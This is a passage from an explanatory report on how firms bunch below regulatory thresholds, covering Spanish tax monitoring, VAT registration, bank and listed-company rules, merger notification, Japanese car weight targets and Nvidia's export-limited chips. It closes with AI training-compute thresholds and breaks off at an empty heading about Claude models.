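Bunching was about twice as strong in industries that sell mainly to other firms, such as metal manufacturing, as in retail and restaurants. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez explain that business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so a skilled auditor can check the seller's accounts against those records. Few diners keep receipts, so even the best auditors have little to check a restaurant's accounts against.

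Firms stayed in the bunching range for two or three years at most. Spain never raised the threshold, so ordinary growth and inflation pushed more firms above it. The special unit was responsible for 11,107 firms in 1995 and 34,923 in 2007, but its staff hardly grew.

Another Spanish threshold helps show how large a cost must be before firms react. Firms with revenue below a set limit paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower on roughly the first €90,000 of profit, and later on the first €120,000. Exceeding the limit therefore cost a firm at most €4,500 a year at first and €6,000 later. The limit moved several times, and firms did not visibly bunch at any of its positions.

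Firms bunched slightly at €4.75 million in revenue, one of three criteria for a compulsory outside audit. The other two are assets above €2.4 million and more than 50 employees, and a firm needs an audit if it meets two of the three for two years running. An audit cost €10,000 to €30,000 a year, or 0.2% to 0.6% of revenue. The small spike probably understates how much firms disliked the audit, since many could cross €4.75 million without needing one and others needed one at much lower revenue.

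### Value-added tax in the UK and Finland

A business registered for value-added tax (VAT) charges the tax on its sales and reclaims the tax on its purchases. In the UK, businesses had to register if their turnover exceeded a threshold, which rose in steps from £58,000 in 2004/05 to £81,000 in 2014/15.

Suppose a hairdresser takes in £81,000 a year, spends £24,000 on supplies including 20% VAT, and cannot raise prices without losing customers. After registering, the hairdresser owes £13,500 on sales and reclaims £4,000, so registration costs £9,500 a year. A graphic designer with the same turnover and expenses, but whose customers are all businesses, can add VAT to every bill because the customers reclaim it. The designer gains £4,000 a year by registering and has no reason to stay below the threshold.

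This explains two patterns that Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in the tax records of 968,353 UK companies (*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*). Companies bunched below the VAT threshold, but 43% of those below it had registered anyway. Almost half of the companies that were registered and below the threshold in 2004/05 were still both three years later, so most had probably not registered by mistake.

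The surplus of companies below the threshold was about 1.4 times the number that would normally fall in a £1,000 band of turnover. That implies an average turnover response of about £1,400, or roughly 2% of the threshold, across both companies that wanted to avoid VAT and companies that did not mind it. The surplus began about £14,000 below the threshold and had no sharp spike, perhaps partly because the data come from corporation tax returns, which define turnover slightly differently than VAT rules do.

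Liu and colleagues then used each company's characteristics to predict whether it would register voluntarily. Among companies unlikely to do so, bunching was nearly three times as strong in industries that sold most to consumers as in those that sold least. It was also stronger in more competitive industries, where sellers find it harder to raise prices. Among companies likely to register, neither factor made a clear difference. The researchers found some signs that companies under-reported their turnover, but could not tell how much of the bunching this explained.

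In Finland, the paperwork seems to deter firms more than the tax does. *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2019) examined a much lower threshold, €8,500 of yearly sales, where firms also bunched heavily. Both the VAT rate and the reporting requirements changed during the study period, and the bunching responded to the reporting requirements rather than the rate.

According to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary from VATT, the Finnish institute where the researchers worked, VAT reporting cost an entrepreneur about €1,600 on average. The threshold's effect on firm size was especially clear among service firms whose owners had low incomes. The researchers found no evidence that firms hid sales or split up, so the owners seem to have sold less.

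The two countries' results are compatible because their thresholds are so different. If the €1,600 paperwork cost is yearly, it equals 19% of sales for a Finnish firm at the threshold. For a UK company with sales of £81,000, the same paperwork would cost less than 2% of sales, while the tax could cost several times more than the paperwork.

### Charities that stop filing

Some organisations respond to a reporting threshold by not filing at all. US charities must file a longer information return with the tax authority once their income passes a set amount. Using the standard method, Marx found that the average charity would cut its reported income by $750 to $1,000 to avoid the longer form. An even larger share of charities failed to file any return when they first had to use the longer form.

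The usual estimators assume that every charity missing above the threshold has moved below it, which is wrong if some have stopped filing. Suppose 1,000 charities would have had incomes just above the threshold. If 100 hold their income down to stay below it and 150 stop filing, 250 charities are missing above the threshold but only 100 extra are below it. An estimator that forces these two numbers to be equal will shift its fitted curve until they match, and can easily overstate the bunching.

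A second difficulty is that a charity's income this year depends on its income last year. A charity that stayed below the threshold last year starts this year from a lower income, even if it no longer cares about the threshold. Over several years, this changes the distribution at income levels where the estimate depends on the threshold having no effect.

*Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) avoids these problems by following each organisation from year to year. The method compares how the incomes of similar charities change as some of them approach the threshold, rather than comparing the number of charities at each income. It also separately counts the charities that drop out. An earlier version (Marx, 2018) reports that standard methods overestimated the bunching among charities.

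Some of the charities that stopped filing may have closed or merged, and others may have carried on without sending in the return. The harm is very different in the two cases, but either way the number of charities above the threshold is a poor guide to how many there really are.

### Banks and listed companies

Larger organisations also bunch, although they can afford lawyers and accountants. The Dodd–Frank Act, the US reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, introduced new duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They had to:

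- run annual stress tests, which simulate how a bank would cope with a crisis
- set up a risk committee with independent directors
- report to the federal consumer finance regulator
- accept a limit on debit card fees

Banks with more than $50 billion also had to write a yearly plan for how they could be wound up.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) compared the sizes of banks before and after the Dodd-Frank Act, using 19 years of bank reports (Columbia Business School). Banks bunched below the act's thresholds. The regulatory costs implied by this bunching were substantial but significantly lower than those banks reported.

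Banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost of regulation, because it helps them argue for deregulation. Suppose a bank with $9.9 billion in assets could earn an extra $8 million a year by growing to $11 billion. If it says the duties above the threshold would cost $20 million a year but grows anyway, those duties probably cost less than $8 million a year, unless the bank is counting on much more growth later.

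The inference is weaker for a bank that stays below, since selling some loans may be a cheap way to avoid the threshold.

Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018. In 2019, regulators replaced the single category of large banks with four, so that banks took on new duties in stages as they grew. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026), which examines bank sizes from 2016 to 2023, finds that bunching below $50 billion declined after the threshold rose and that new bunching appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion.

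The bunching moved when the rule changed, so the rule very likely caused it. Spreading the duties over several thresholds made each step smaller but did not eliminate bunching. Several banks still grew past their thresholds, as the Cleveland Fed also reports. Few US banks are near $100 billion, so the decisions of a handful can create or remove the pattern.

Many US disclosure and governance rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant bunching below several float thresholds, compared with company sizes in the years before each rule. They estimate that the rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value. The published version covers three rules, the cheapest of which costs 1.2%.

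A company cannot set its float exactly because its share price changes every day, but it can influence the float, for example by borrowing instead of issuing shares. Columbia Business School lists this shift from equity to debt as one way to stay below the threshold. Such a company may produce as much as before but finance itself differently, perhaps at a higher cost.

Evidence from the $75 million threshold, one of the best-known float thresholds, suggests more modest costs. Bunching appeared there after the accounting reforms of 2002, but it was fairly small and had practically vanished by 2010–2015. But weak bunching does not prove that the rules cost firms little, because holding down the float may itself be expensive, and nobody can observe that expense directly.

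The rules affect a private company's decision to list more than a listed company's decision to leave the stock market. That would make sense if much of the cost comes when a company first lists, since a listed company has already paid it. Still, Ewens and colleagues find that regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

Multinational groups with more than €750 million in revenue must report their profits and taxes in each country to tax authorities. This threshold is the nearest in size to the $500 million revenue trigger in the US laws on AI. *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (2025) describes the reporting as a deterrent to aggressive tax planning. The main cost of crossing the threshold may therefore be extra tax, as with monitoring in Spain, and a group that already pays its full share has much less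 to lose.

### Mergers below the notification threshold

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. Smaller deals are exempt from notification but not from competition law, so the authorities can still challenge them if they learn of them. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption is based on the assumption that small mergers rarely do much harm.

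In 2001 an amendment abruptly raised the merger notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors in this size range rose sharply. Mergers might have become more common anyway, so Wollmann compared the change with trends among deals that the amendment did not affect, and found that practically all of the rise was a response to the weaker scrutiny.

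This design does not require estimating a smooth curve around the threshold. It also captures abandoned deals, which a histogram of deal sizes could miss. Before 2001, a company that expected the authorities to block a $30 million purchase of a competitor might have dropped the idea. That would not have added to any bunching just below $15 million, because no seller would accept half the price.

*New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019), a post on the competition law and economics blog Truth on the Market, objected that the additional mergers might be harmless. Wollmann had acknowledged that the data could not rule this out. Competitors sometimes merge to cut costs, and a company may avoid notification only to save time and legal fees.

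Wollmann's work on dialysis clinics answers part of this objection. *How to Get Away with Merger* found that mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, while those above the threshold did not. The exempt mergers left patients with fewer competing providers, and the quality of care fell, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths. According to Wollmann's summary, the study covers 1996 to 2017, and the current notification threshold is $134 million. The findings may not apply to industries where customers can travel further or switch suppliers more easily.

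### Splitting and regrouping

A company can also stay below a threshold by splitting up, if the law counts each part separately. In Spain, the monitoring threshold applies to each legal entity, not to the corporate group. A company with €9 million in revenue could move half of its business to a new subsidiary, leaving two firms with €4.5 million each. Spain combines revenue only for consolidated fiscal groups, in which the parent owns at least 75% of each subsidiary and all the firms share the same activity. Few smaller firms belong to such a group.

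Spain's tax agency has documented companies splitting up to stay below the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research by Kazuki Onji on Japan, where larger firms seem to have posed as several small ones to avoid VAT. Splitting may partly explain why bunching in Spain is spread out, because a company that splits in two is unlikely to leave either half just below the threshold.

Splitting can also distort a study that covers only separate companies. UK companies under common control may register for VAT as one group and file a single return. Liu and colleagues left these groups out because they were studying independent companies, so their results provide little evidence about how larger businesses arrange their subsidiaries.

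The US laws on AI count affiliates' revenue, so splitting up would not help a developer stay below $500 million unless it sold part of the business outright and gave up that part's income.

### Crossing costs as a share of firm value

These studies measure costs differently, but some of their results are roughly comparable. If a company's value is proportional to its profit, a permanent cost equal to 5% of annual profit lowers that value by about 5%.

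| Threshold | Cost of crossing | Approximate share of firm value |
|---|---|---|
| Finland: VAT, €8,500 in sales | €1,600 in paperwork | At least 19% |
| Spain: outside audit, €4.75 million in revenue | €10,000 to €30,000 a year | 4% to 12% |
| Spain: tax monitoring, €6.01 million in revenue | About €21,000 a year in corporate tax | 8% |
| United States: rules based on public float | Total for the median listed company | 4.1% |

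The Finnish share is a minimum because profit cannot exceed sales, and it assumes the owner pays €1,600 every year. The Spanish audit share comes directly from the fees, which were 4% to 12% of average reported profit.

The figure for tax monitoring is my own rough calculation, which assumes a firm with €6 million in revenue and a true taxable profit of 6% of that, or €360,000.

If the firm reports only 5% while below the threshold, it pays 35% tax on €300,000 and keeps €255,000. Once it has to report everything, it keeps €234,000. Including VAT and payroll tax would make the loss larger, but the firm already owed this money, so the loss is not a compliance cost in the usual sense.

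The other studies give no comparable share. Bunching in the UK mostly reflects the tax itself, since Liu and colleagues describe compliance costs there as relatively small. A charity has no owners and no market value, so the $750 to $1,000 measures only how much income it would forgo, or leave unreported, to avoid a longer form. For banks, the main result is that the cost is lower than they say. In the merger study, companies that avoided notification probably worried less about the filing than about the authorities blocking the deal.

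### Which firms resemble AI developers

The Finnish entrepreneurs are the least like AI developers. They do the paperwork themselves, its cost is large relative to their earnings, and they can stay below the threshold by turning down a few customers. A developer with almost $500 million in revenue has lawyers, thousands of customers and investors who expect growth, and a fixed compliance cost is a far smaller share of its sales. Chinese manufacturers seemed unwilling to understate their sales because others judged them by that figure, and a developer trying to raise money has a similar reason to report all of its revenue.

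Banks and listed companies are closer to AI developers in size and organisation, and their behaviour shows that large companies respond to thresholds. But a bank grows fairly slowly and can sell assets when it nears a threshold. A developer that doubles its revenue every year would take only about six weeks to grow through the widest range over which Spanish firms seem to have cut their reported revenue.

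Some developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, much as some UK companies registered for VAT when they didn't have to. A developer whose business customers want such documents may lose little by crossing a threshold that requires them.

Mergers may be the closest comparison for compute triggers. Revenue comes from many customers over a year, but a company decides the size of a merger or training run before it commits most of the money. The company can therefore compare the planned size with the threshold, and it may change or drop the project without leaving a trace in the data.

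## Vehicle design near fuel-economy thresholds

Like a company planning a merger, a carmaker can check its plans against a threshold in advance. Engineers can weigh a prototype, test its fuel economy and adjust it until it just qualifies for better treatment. This gives them much finer control than a shop owner has over annual sales, so friction should obscure less of their response to the threshold.

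### Cars tuned to a cut-off

The US Gas Guzzler Tax of 1978 applies to cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps as fuel economy falls. According to R&D World, a car rated at 18.5 miles per gallon (mpg) incurs a tax of $2,100, while one rated at 18.4 mpg incurs $2,600. If both are driven 12,000 miles in a year, the first uses only about three and a half gallons less. Raising a car's rating from 18.4 to 18.5 mpg therefore saves $500 in tax, while raising it from 18.5 to 19 mpg would save more fuel but no tax.

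Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that manufacturers adjust their ratings precisely enough to land just on the favourable side of these cut-offs. They found the same with fuel-economy labels, which round to the nearest whole number, so that 22.4 mpg becomes 22 and 22.5 becomes 23. No tax depends on the label, but buyers see a difference of a full 1 mpg. Their 2010 draft also covers Canadian policies. Under a scheme from 2007, a car that got 43 mpg earned a $2,000 rebate and one that got 42 mpg earned $1,500.

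The changes are small and legal. A manufacturer can recalibrate the engine, use a slipperier lubricant, fit different tyres or smooth the bodywork a little. Slemrod told R&D World that carmakers are reluctant to discuss the practice, but that officials and experts who had worked in the industry confirmed it.

### Japan's weight steps

The Gas Guzzler Tax depends only on fuel economy, which is what it is meant to improve. Other rules set a product's target according to a second attribute. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, study the effects of such rules, which usually give an easier target to products that would find a common one hard to meet. For example, many countries let a large refrigerator use more energy than a small one. For cars, the requirement has the form

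e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is fuel economy, a is the second attribute, such as weight, σ(a) is the part of the target that varies with that attribute, and κ sets the overall strictness. If the target falls as weight rises, a manufacturer can comply by making a car more economical or by making it heavier.

Japan has used weight-based fuel-economy targets since 1979, and they fall in steps as weight rises. Until the government announced new steps in 2009, the target was 13 km per litre for a car weighing 1,510 kg and 10.5 for one weighing 1,520 kg. Each company has to meet the average of its cars' targets, weighted by sales, and cannot buy credits from a competitor that has exceeded its own requirement.

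Ito and Sallee's 2014 working paper uses data on all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year. Weight is the running variable, and the heavier side of each threshold is favourable. The table shows the results for 2001 to 2008, excluding kei cars, which are very small cars with engines under 0.66 litres.

| Weight at the step (kg) | Target below and above the step (km per litre) | Models at the step, compared with the number expected | Estimated weight added (kg) |
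|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 18.8 and 17.9 | 2.1 times | 52 |
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 |
| 2,270 | 7.8 and 6.4 | 2.5 times | 138 |

The data record weight to the nearest 10 kg, and almost all of the excess is in the single 10-kg bin that starts at each step. This bunching is far sharper than in most studies of firms. When the steps moved in 2009, the spikes moved with them, which leaves little doubt that the rule caused the spikes.

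Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier because of the rule. Their estimates for each step, including those for kei cars, add up to about 1,040 of the 10,500 yearly model records for 2001 to 2008. For the narrower steps of 2009 to 2013, the estimates add up to about 420 of 7,200, or 6%.

Ito and Sallee also estimate that the affected models gained 110 kg on average, roughly a tenth of their weight. This figure is less certain than the number of affected models because the steps are too close together to leave a clearly unaffected range around each one. They therefore had to assume where the extra cars came from, and they assumed that every car at a step would otherwise have been between that step and the one below.

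The estimated weight gain therefore depends heavily on how far apart the steps are. If cars came evenly from across a 250-kg interval, they would gain 125 kg on average, and the estimates for such intervals range from 115 to 147 kg. For the newer intervals of 110 or 120 kg, the estimates range from 50 to 69 kg. The true gain is larger if some cars moved up two steps, as the later data suggest, and smaller if most cars came from just below the step, though Ito and Sallee argue that this would have left visible holes in the distribution.

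Added weight raises fuel consumption, which works against the purpose of the rule. It also protects a car's occupants but endangers other people on the road. Ito and Sallee estimate that this added danger costs about $2,000 per affected car and $1.0 billion a year for Japan, with roughly 100 more deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

They offer these figures only as a rough guide. They get the yearly total by applying the 10% share to 5 million sales, but 10% is the share of models affected, and those models may sell better or worse than others. The calculation also uses the weight gains under the older, wider steps.

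### A subsidy with two ways to qualify

In 2009, Japan also introduced a subsidy for individual models. Buyers received about $1,000, or $700 for a kei car, if the model already met the new fuel-economy target for its weight, and more if it beat the target by 10% or 20%. A manufacturer could make a model qualify by improving its fuel economy, adding enough weight to reach an easier target, or both. Ito and Sallee call this a double notch because eligibility depends on two variables, fuel economy and weight.

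Ito and Sallee matched 675 models from 2008 with their 2012 versions to see how manufacturers got cars to qualify, which a histogram of weights cannot show. Models that started close to the qualifying threshold were the most likely to cross it, and those that crossed usually ended up just above it. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified had become both heavier and more fuel-efficient.

Kei cars faced nearly the same target at any weight, and most of those that qualified became slightly lighter. This contrast suggests that the rule, rather than a general fashion for heavier cars, caused the weight gain in other cars. But kei car buyers may care more about fuel costs, which could also explain the difference.

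Ito and Sallee used these choices to estimate the combined cost of each kind of change to a manufacturer and its customers. They treated the 2008 design as the best one for both and assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square, so small changes cost little. Under these assumptions, changing a car's weight by 100 kg costs about $1,600, and changing its fuel consumption by 1 litre per 100 km costs about $1,500.

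Suppose a car weighed 1,400 kg in 2008 and got 14 km per litre. Its new target is 15.8 km per litre, but from 1,430 kg the target is only 14.4. Applying their estimates gives these costs:

| Way to qualify | New weight | New fuel economy | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve fuel economy only | 1,400 kg | 15.8 km per litre | About $990 |
| Add weight and improve fuel economy slightly | 1,430 kg | 14.4 km per litre | About $200 |

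Either way the car earns the $1,000 subsidy, but adding weight costs about a fifth as much and improves km per litre by less than a quarter as much. When Ito and Sallee also accounted for the company-wide standard, their estimates of both costs roughly doubled, and only the heavier car would be worth making for the subsidy alone.

### Whether weight-based targets are worth the distortion

Weight-based targets can save the same total amount of fuel at lower cost, because an easier target for heavy cars spreads the effort more evenly. If every car had to meet the same target, some small cars would comply without any change while large ones would need expensive improvements.

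Credit trading equalizes the cost of further fuel-economy improvements across companies without rewarding weight. A company that makes large cars can pay one that makes small cars to exceed its target, and both keep making improvements until the next one would cost more than a credit. Ito and Sallee prove that, with a competitive credit market, the best target does not vary with weight.

They also simulated three rules that cut average fuel consumption by the same amount, about 10%.

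| Rule | Cost per car | Part due to added weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based target that each car must meet | $1,843 | $524 |
| Same target for every car, without trading | $3,590 | None |
| Same target for every car, with trading | $731 | None |

The dollar amounts again roughly double in the second version of the model, but the ranking stays the same. The simulation assumes that no car model leaves the market and that the same change costs the same for every car. It also omits the danger to other road users. Ito and Sallee put that danger at about $18 per added kilogram, so the average gain of 33 kg would add roughly $600 per car to the cost of the weight-based rule. That rule would still be cheaper than a uniform target without trading.

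Without trading, the target's slope should be flatter the more easily manufacturers can change the attribute. Ito and Sallee note that regulators in Japan and the United States instead fit the slope to the cars already on sale. That approach would be right only if nobody redesigned a car in response.

### Replacing the steps with a slope

US fuel-economy targets fall continuously, without steps, as a car's footprint grows. Footprint is the area between the wheels (wheelbase multiplied by track width). One reason for using footprint rather than weight, according to Resources for the Future's *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review*, is that a weight-based rule gives a company a stricter target when it switches to lighter materials, which discourages a useful way to save fuel.

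Manufacturers still gain from making cars larger when the fuel-economy target falls continuously with size. Suppose the target falls by 0.5 mpg for each extra square foot, and a manufacturer would pay $60 to avoid having to raise a car's fuel economy by 1 mpg. Each extra square foot is then worth $30, whatever the car's size. If the target instead drops by 2.5 mpg every five square feet, reaching the next step is worth $150, and any smaller increase is worth nothing.

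If enlarging a car by x square feet costs $15x², and cars would otherwise be spread evenly across sizes, the two schedules have these effects:

| | Slope | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that grow | All of them, by 1 square foot | The 63% within 3.2 square feet of the next step |
| Average growth across all cars | 1 square foot | 1 square foot |
| Average cost of that growth | $15 | $32 |
| Effect on a histogram of sizes | The whole distribution shifts | A spike at each step |

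A slope halves the waste compared with steps, because no carmaker enlarges a car by three square feet just to reach the next step. But the average increase in size is the same under both. That equality depends on the assumed costs and on car sizes being evenly spread, though under almost any assumptions a slope gives carmakers some reason to enlarge their cars.

The estimators used for notches and kinks cannot measure this response directly, because a smooth slope creates no irregularity at a known point. If every car is a square foot larger than it would have been, the histogram of car sizes shifts but gains no spike or gap.

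### Predicted and observed footprints in the United States

*Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) used a simulation because there was no spike to measure. In the model, competing manufacturers could change a car's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or accept slower acceleration in return for better fuel economy. According to Science & Enterprise, manufacturers could also adjust prices, and the simulation covered 473 vehicles in 21 scenarios.

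Vehicles grew in 20 of the scenarios. The predicted increase in average footprint for 2014 ranged from 1 to 16 square feet, which would lower fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), a University of Michigan release, Skerlos compared the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

Actual growth has been near the bottom of that range. Resources for the Future's *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production* reports that the average footprint rose by about 4% between 2011 and 2022. For a 46-square-foot car such as the 2012 Ford Fusion, that is just under two square feet. Some of the increase probably reflects buyers switching to larger types of vehicle, rather than manufacturers enlarging existing models.

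It is also unclear how much of the growth the standard caused, since buyers may have wanted larger vehicles anyway. EPIC's *Fuel standards are supersizing our vehicles* points to Japan's weight clusters as a guide to the effects of the US rules, but weight is probably easier to add than footprint. A manufacturer can add 20 kg with heavier parts or more equipment, whereas increasing the footprint requires moving the wheels farther apart.

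The US rules do contain one boundary that works like a notch, the line between cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets separate and less strict targets for light trucks. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), NHTSA's proposal for a looser standard, attributes the near-disappearance of the station wagon to this division. Station wagons count as cars, while many of the minivans and crossovers that replaced them count as light trucks.

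Resources for the Future reports that cars made up about 65% of total sales in 2011 and 40% in 2022. The decline fits NHTSA's account, but a change in buyers' tastes could also explain it, and NHTSA was arguing for weaker rules. A smoother footprint curve would not remove the incentive to change a vehicle's category, because a manufacturer can do that without changing the vehicle's size.

The incentive to build larger vehicles depends on the cost of missing the target, which has fallen. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports that Congress reduced the civil penalties to zero in July 2025. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its separate limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions (EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*).

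NHTSA then loosened the fuel-economy standard itself in a final rule that its administrator signed on 25 September 2026. The agency expects new vehicles to average 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the previous rule and about 30.1 in 2024. In practice, the change mostly affects models from 2028 onwards. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities has sued to overturn the rule, and CBS News reports that environmental groups have also sued.

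If the footprint curve caused much of the earlier growth, vehicles should now grow more slowly. The incentive may not vanish, since manufacturers might expect a later government to restore the penalties, and Japanese manufacturers adjusted their cars years before the law required them to comply. High fuel prices could also slow the growth, so a slowdown would not by itself show that the curve had caused the earlier growth.

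### Improving only the test result

Manufacturers can also raise a car's official fuel-economy rating by more than they improve its fuel economy on the road. Some gap between the two is normal. NHTSA (2022) put real-world fuel economy at 20% to 30% below the level the standard nominally required. But a gap that widens after a rule becomes stricter suggests that engineers are designing for the test.

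The US rules have also given credit for some technologies that the laboratory test does not measure, such as systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary. In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA argues that these credits led manufacturers to install equipment with uncertain benefits on the road.

Reynaert and Sallee examine the consequences of manipulating fuel-economy tests in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?* (2019). Buyers do not necessarily lose. Suppose a real improvement costs $1,000 per car and saves the buyer $700 in fuel, while manipulating the test costs $100 and saves no fuel. If competition passes these costs on to buyers, the manipulated car is $900 cheaper but uses $700 more fuel, so the buyer is $200 better off. If the real improvement would have saved $1,200 in fuel, the buyer is $300 worse off.

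Some buyers also choose the wrong car because they believe the rating. Whether or not buyers gain, everyone else doesn't get the reduction in pollution that the rule was supposed to bring.

Designers of cars, and of AI chips built to legal limits, have reason to change whichever attribute gets them better treatment at the lowest cost. Japanese manufacturers near a step in the fuel-economy standard often changed weight. Manufacturers near a Gas Guzzler cut-off changed fuel economy by a few tenths of a mile per gallon, and under the US standard they may have changed a vehicle's legal category more than its footprint. A regulator that checks only for spikes in the attribute named in the rule could miss much of the response.

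## AI chips and models near legal thresholds

The US government limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed products that just fit the limits. This is clear without a histogram because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications and usually sells an unrestricted version elsewhere, which shows roughly what the Chinese version would have been without the rule.

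### Nvidia's chips for China

The Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that reached both a threshold for processing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the data exchange rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

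A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could choose which attribute to reduce, much as Japanese carmakers could choose between weight and fuel economy. Nvidia gave the A800 a slower connection to other chips than the A100 has. This is a disadvantage when thousands of chips train a model together, but a single A800 calculates as fast as an A100.

In October 2023 the department dropped connection speed from the rule and adopted two new measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. If its TPP had reached 2,400, Nvidia would have had to notify the government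 before exporting the chip to China, and at 4,800 Nvidia would have needed a licence.

Three other chips also ended up just below a threshold in the 2023 rule:

| Chip | Measure | Threshold | Chip's value | Distance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density, for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 | 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.8% |
| L2 | TPP, for chips with a density of at least 3.2 | 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
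| RTX 4090 D (for gaming) | TPP | 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |

The gaming chip is the easiest to compare with its unrestricted version, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia got the gaming chip below 4,800 mainly by disabling about 11% of the processor cores.

Nvidia cut performance far more for the H20, whose TPP is only about 15% of the H100's. No French firm would accept so large a reduction to stay at 49 employees. But the Chinese market was large, and Nvidia could not sell the H100 there without a licence. The 2023 rule also did not limit memory size or speed, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the original H100. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, so the H20 was a better product than one would expect from its TPP.

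Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would restrict the new chip the next day. The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20, and for chips with similar memory or connection speeds, until April 2025, under the next administration. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to allow sales again in return for 15% of the revenue.

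Designing a chip to just fit a rule is a risky investment when the government can change the rule quickly. Keeping a model just under the EU's compute trigger of 10^25 FLOP is risky too, because the Commission can designate a model below that level as having systemic risk.

In January 2026 the department began to consider licences case by case for much faster chips, provided that their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is within 1% of the threshold, closer than the H20 was to 2,400. But AMD cannot have designed the MI325X to fit this threshold, because it launched the chip in 2024, before the threshold existed. The government may have chosen the number with existing chips in mind. A chart without launch dates would therefore make the MI325X and the H20 look like the same kind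 of avoidance.

### How many models exceed the compute thresholds

AI models rarely come with a specification sheet that lists their training compute. Meta is a partial exception, having published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model. For most leading models, outsiders have to estimate the number, often with the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the EU threshold. If the developer discloses neither figure and the number of tokens could be between 10 and 30 trillion, the estimate ranges from 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,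 and outsiders can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. Far fewer were above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of the first. Both counts have almost certainly risen since.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed the 10^26 threshold. These are 90% intervals, and the top of each is about three times the bottom. In the forecast, the number of new models above each threshold also grows every year, so a regulator would have more new models to supervise each year.

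The forecast also includes a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Under this moving threshold, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Developers would find it harder to aim just below a moving threshold, because they would have to guess how much compute their competitors were about to use.

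Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching among AI models. Epoch considers even its more confident compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of about three. A model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be estimated at anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, a range wide enough to hide the kind of pattern seen in Nvidia's chips.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

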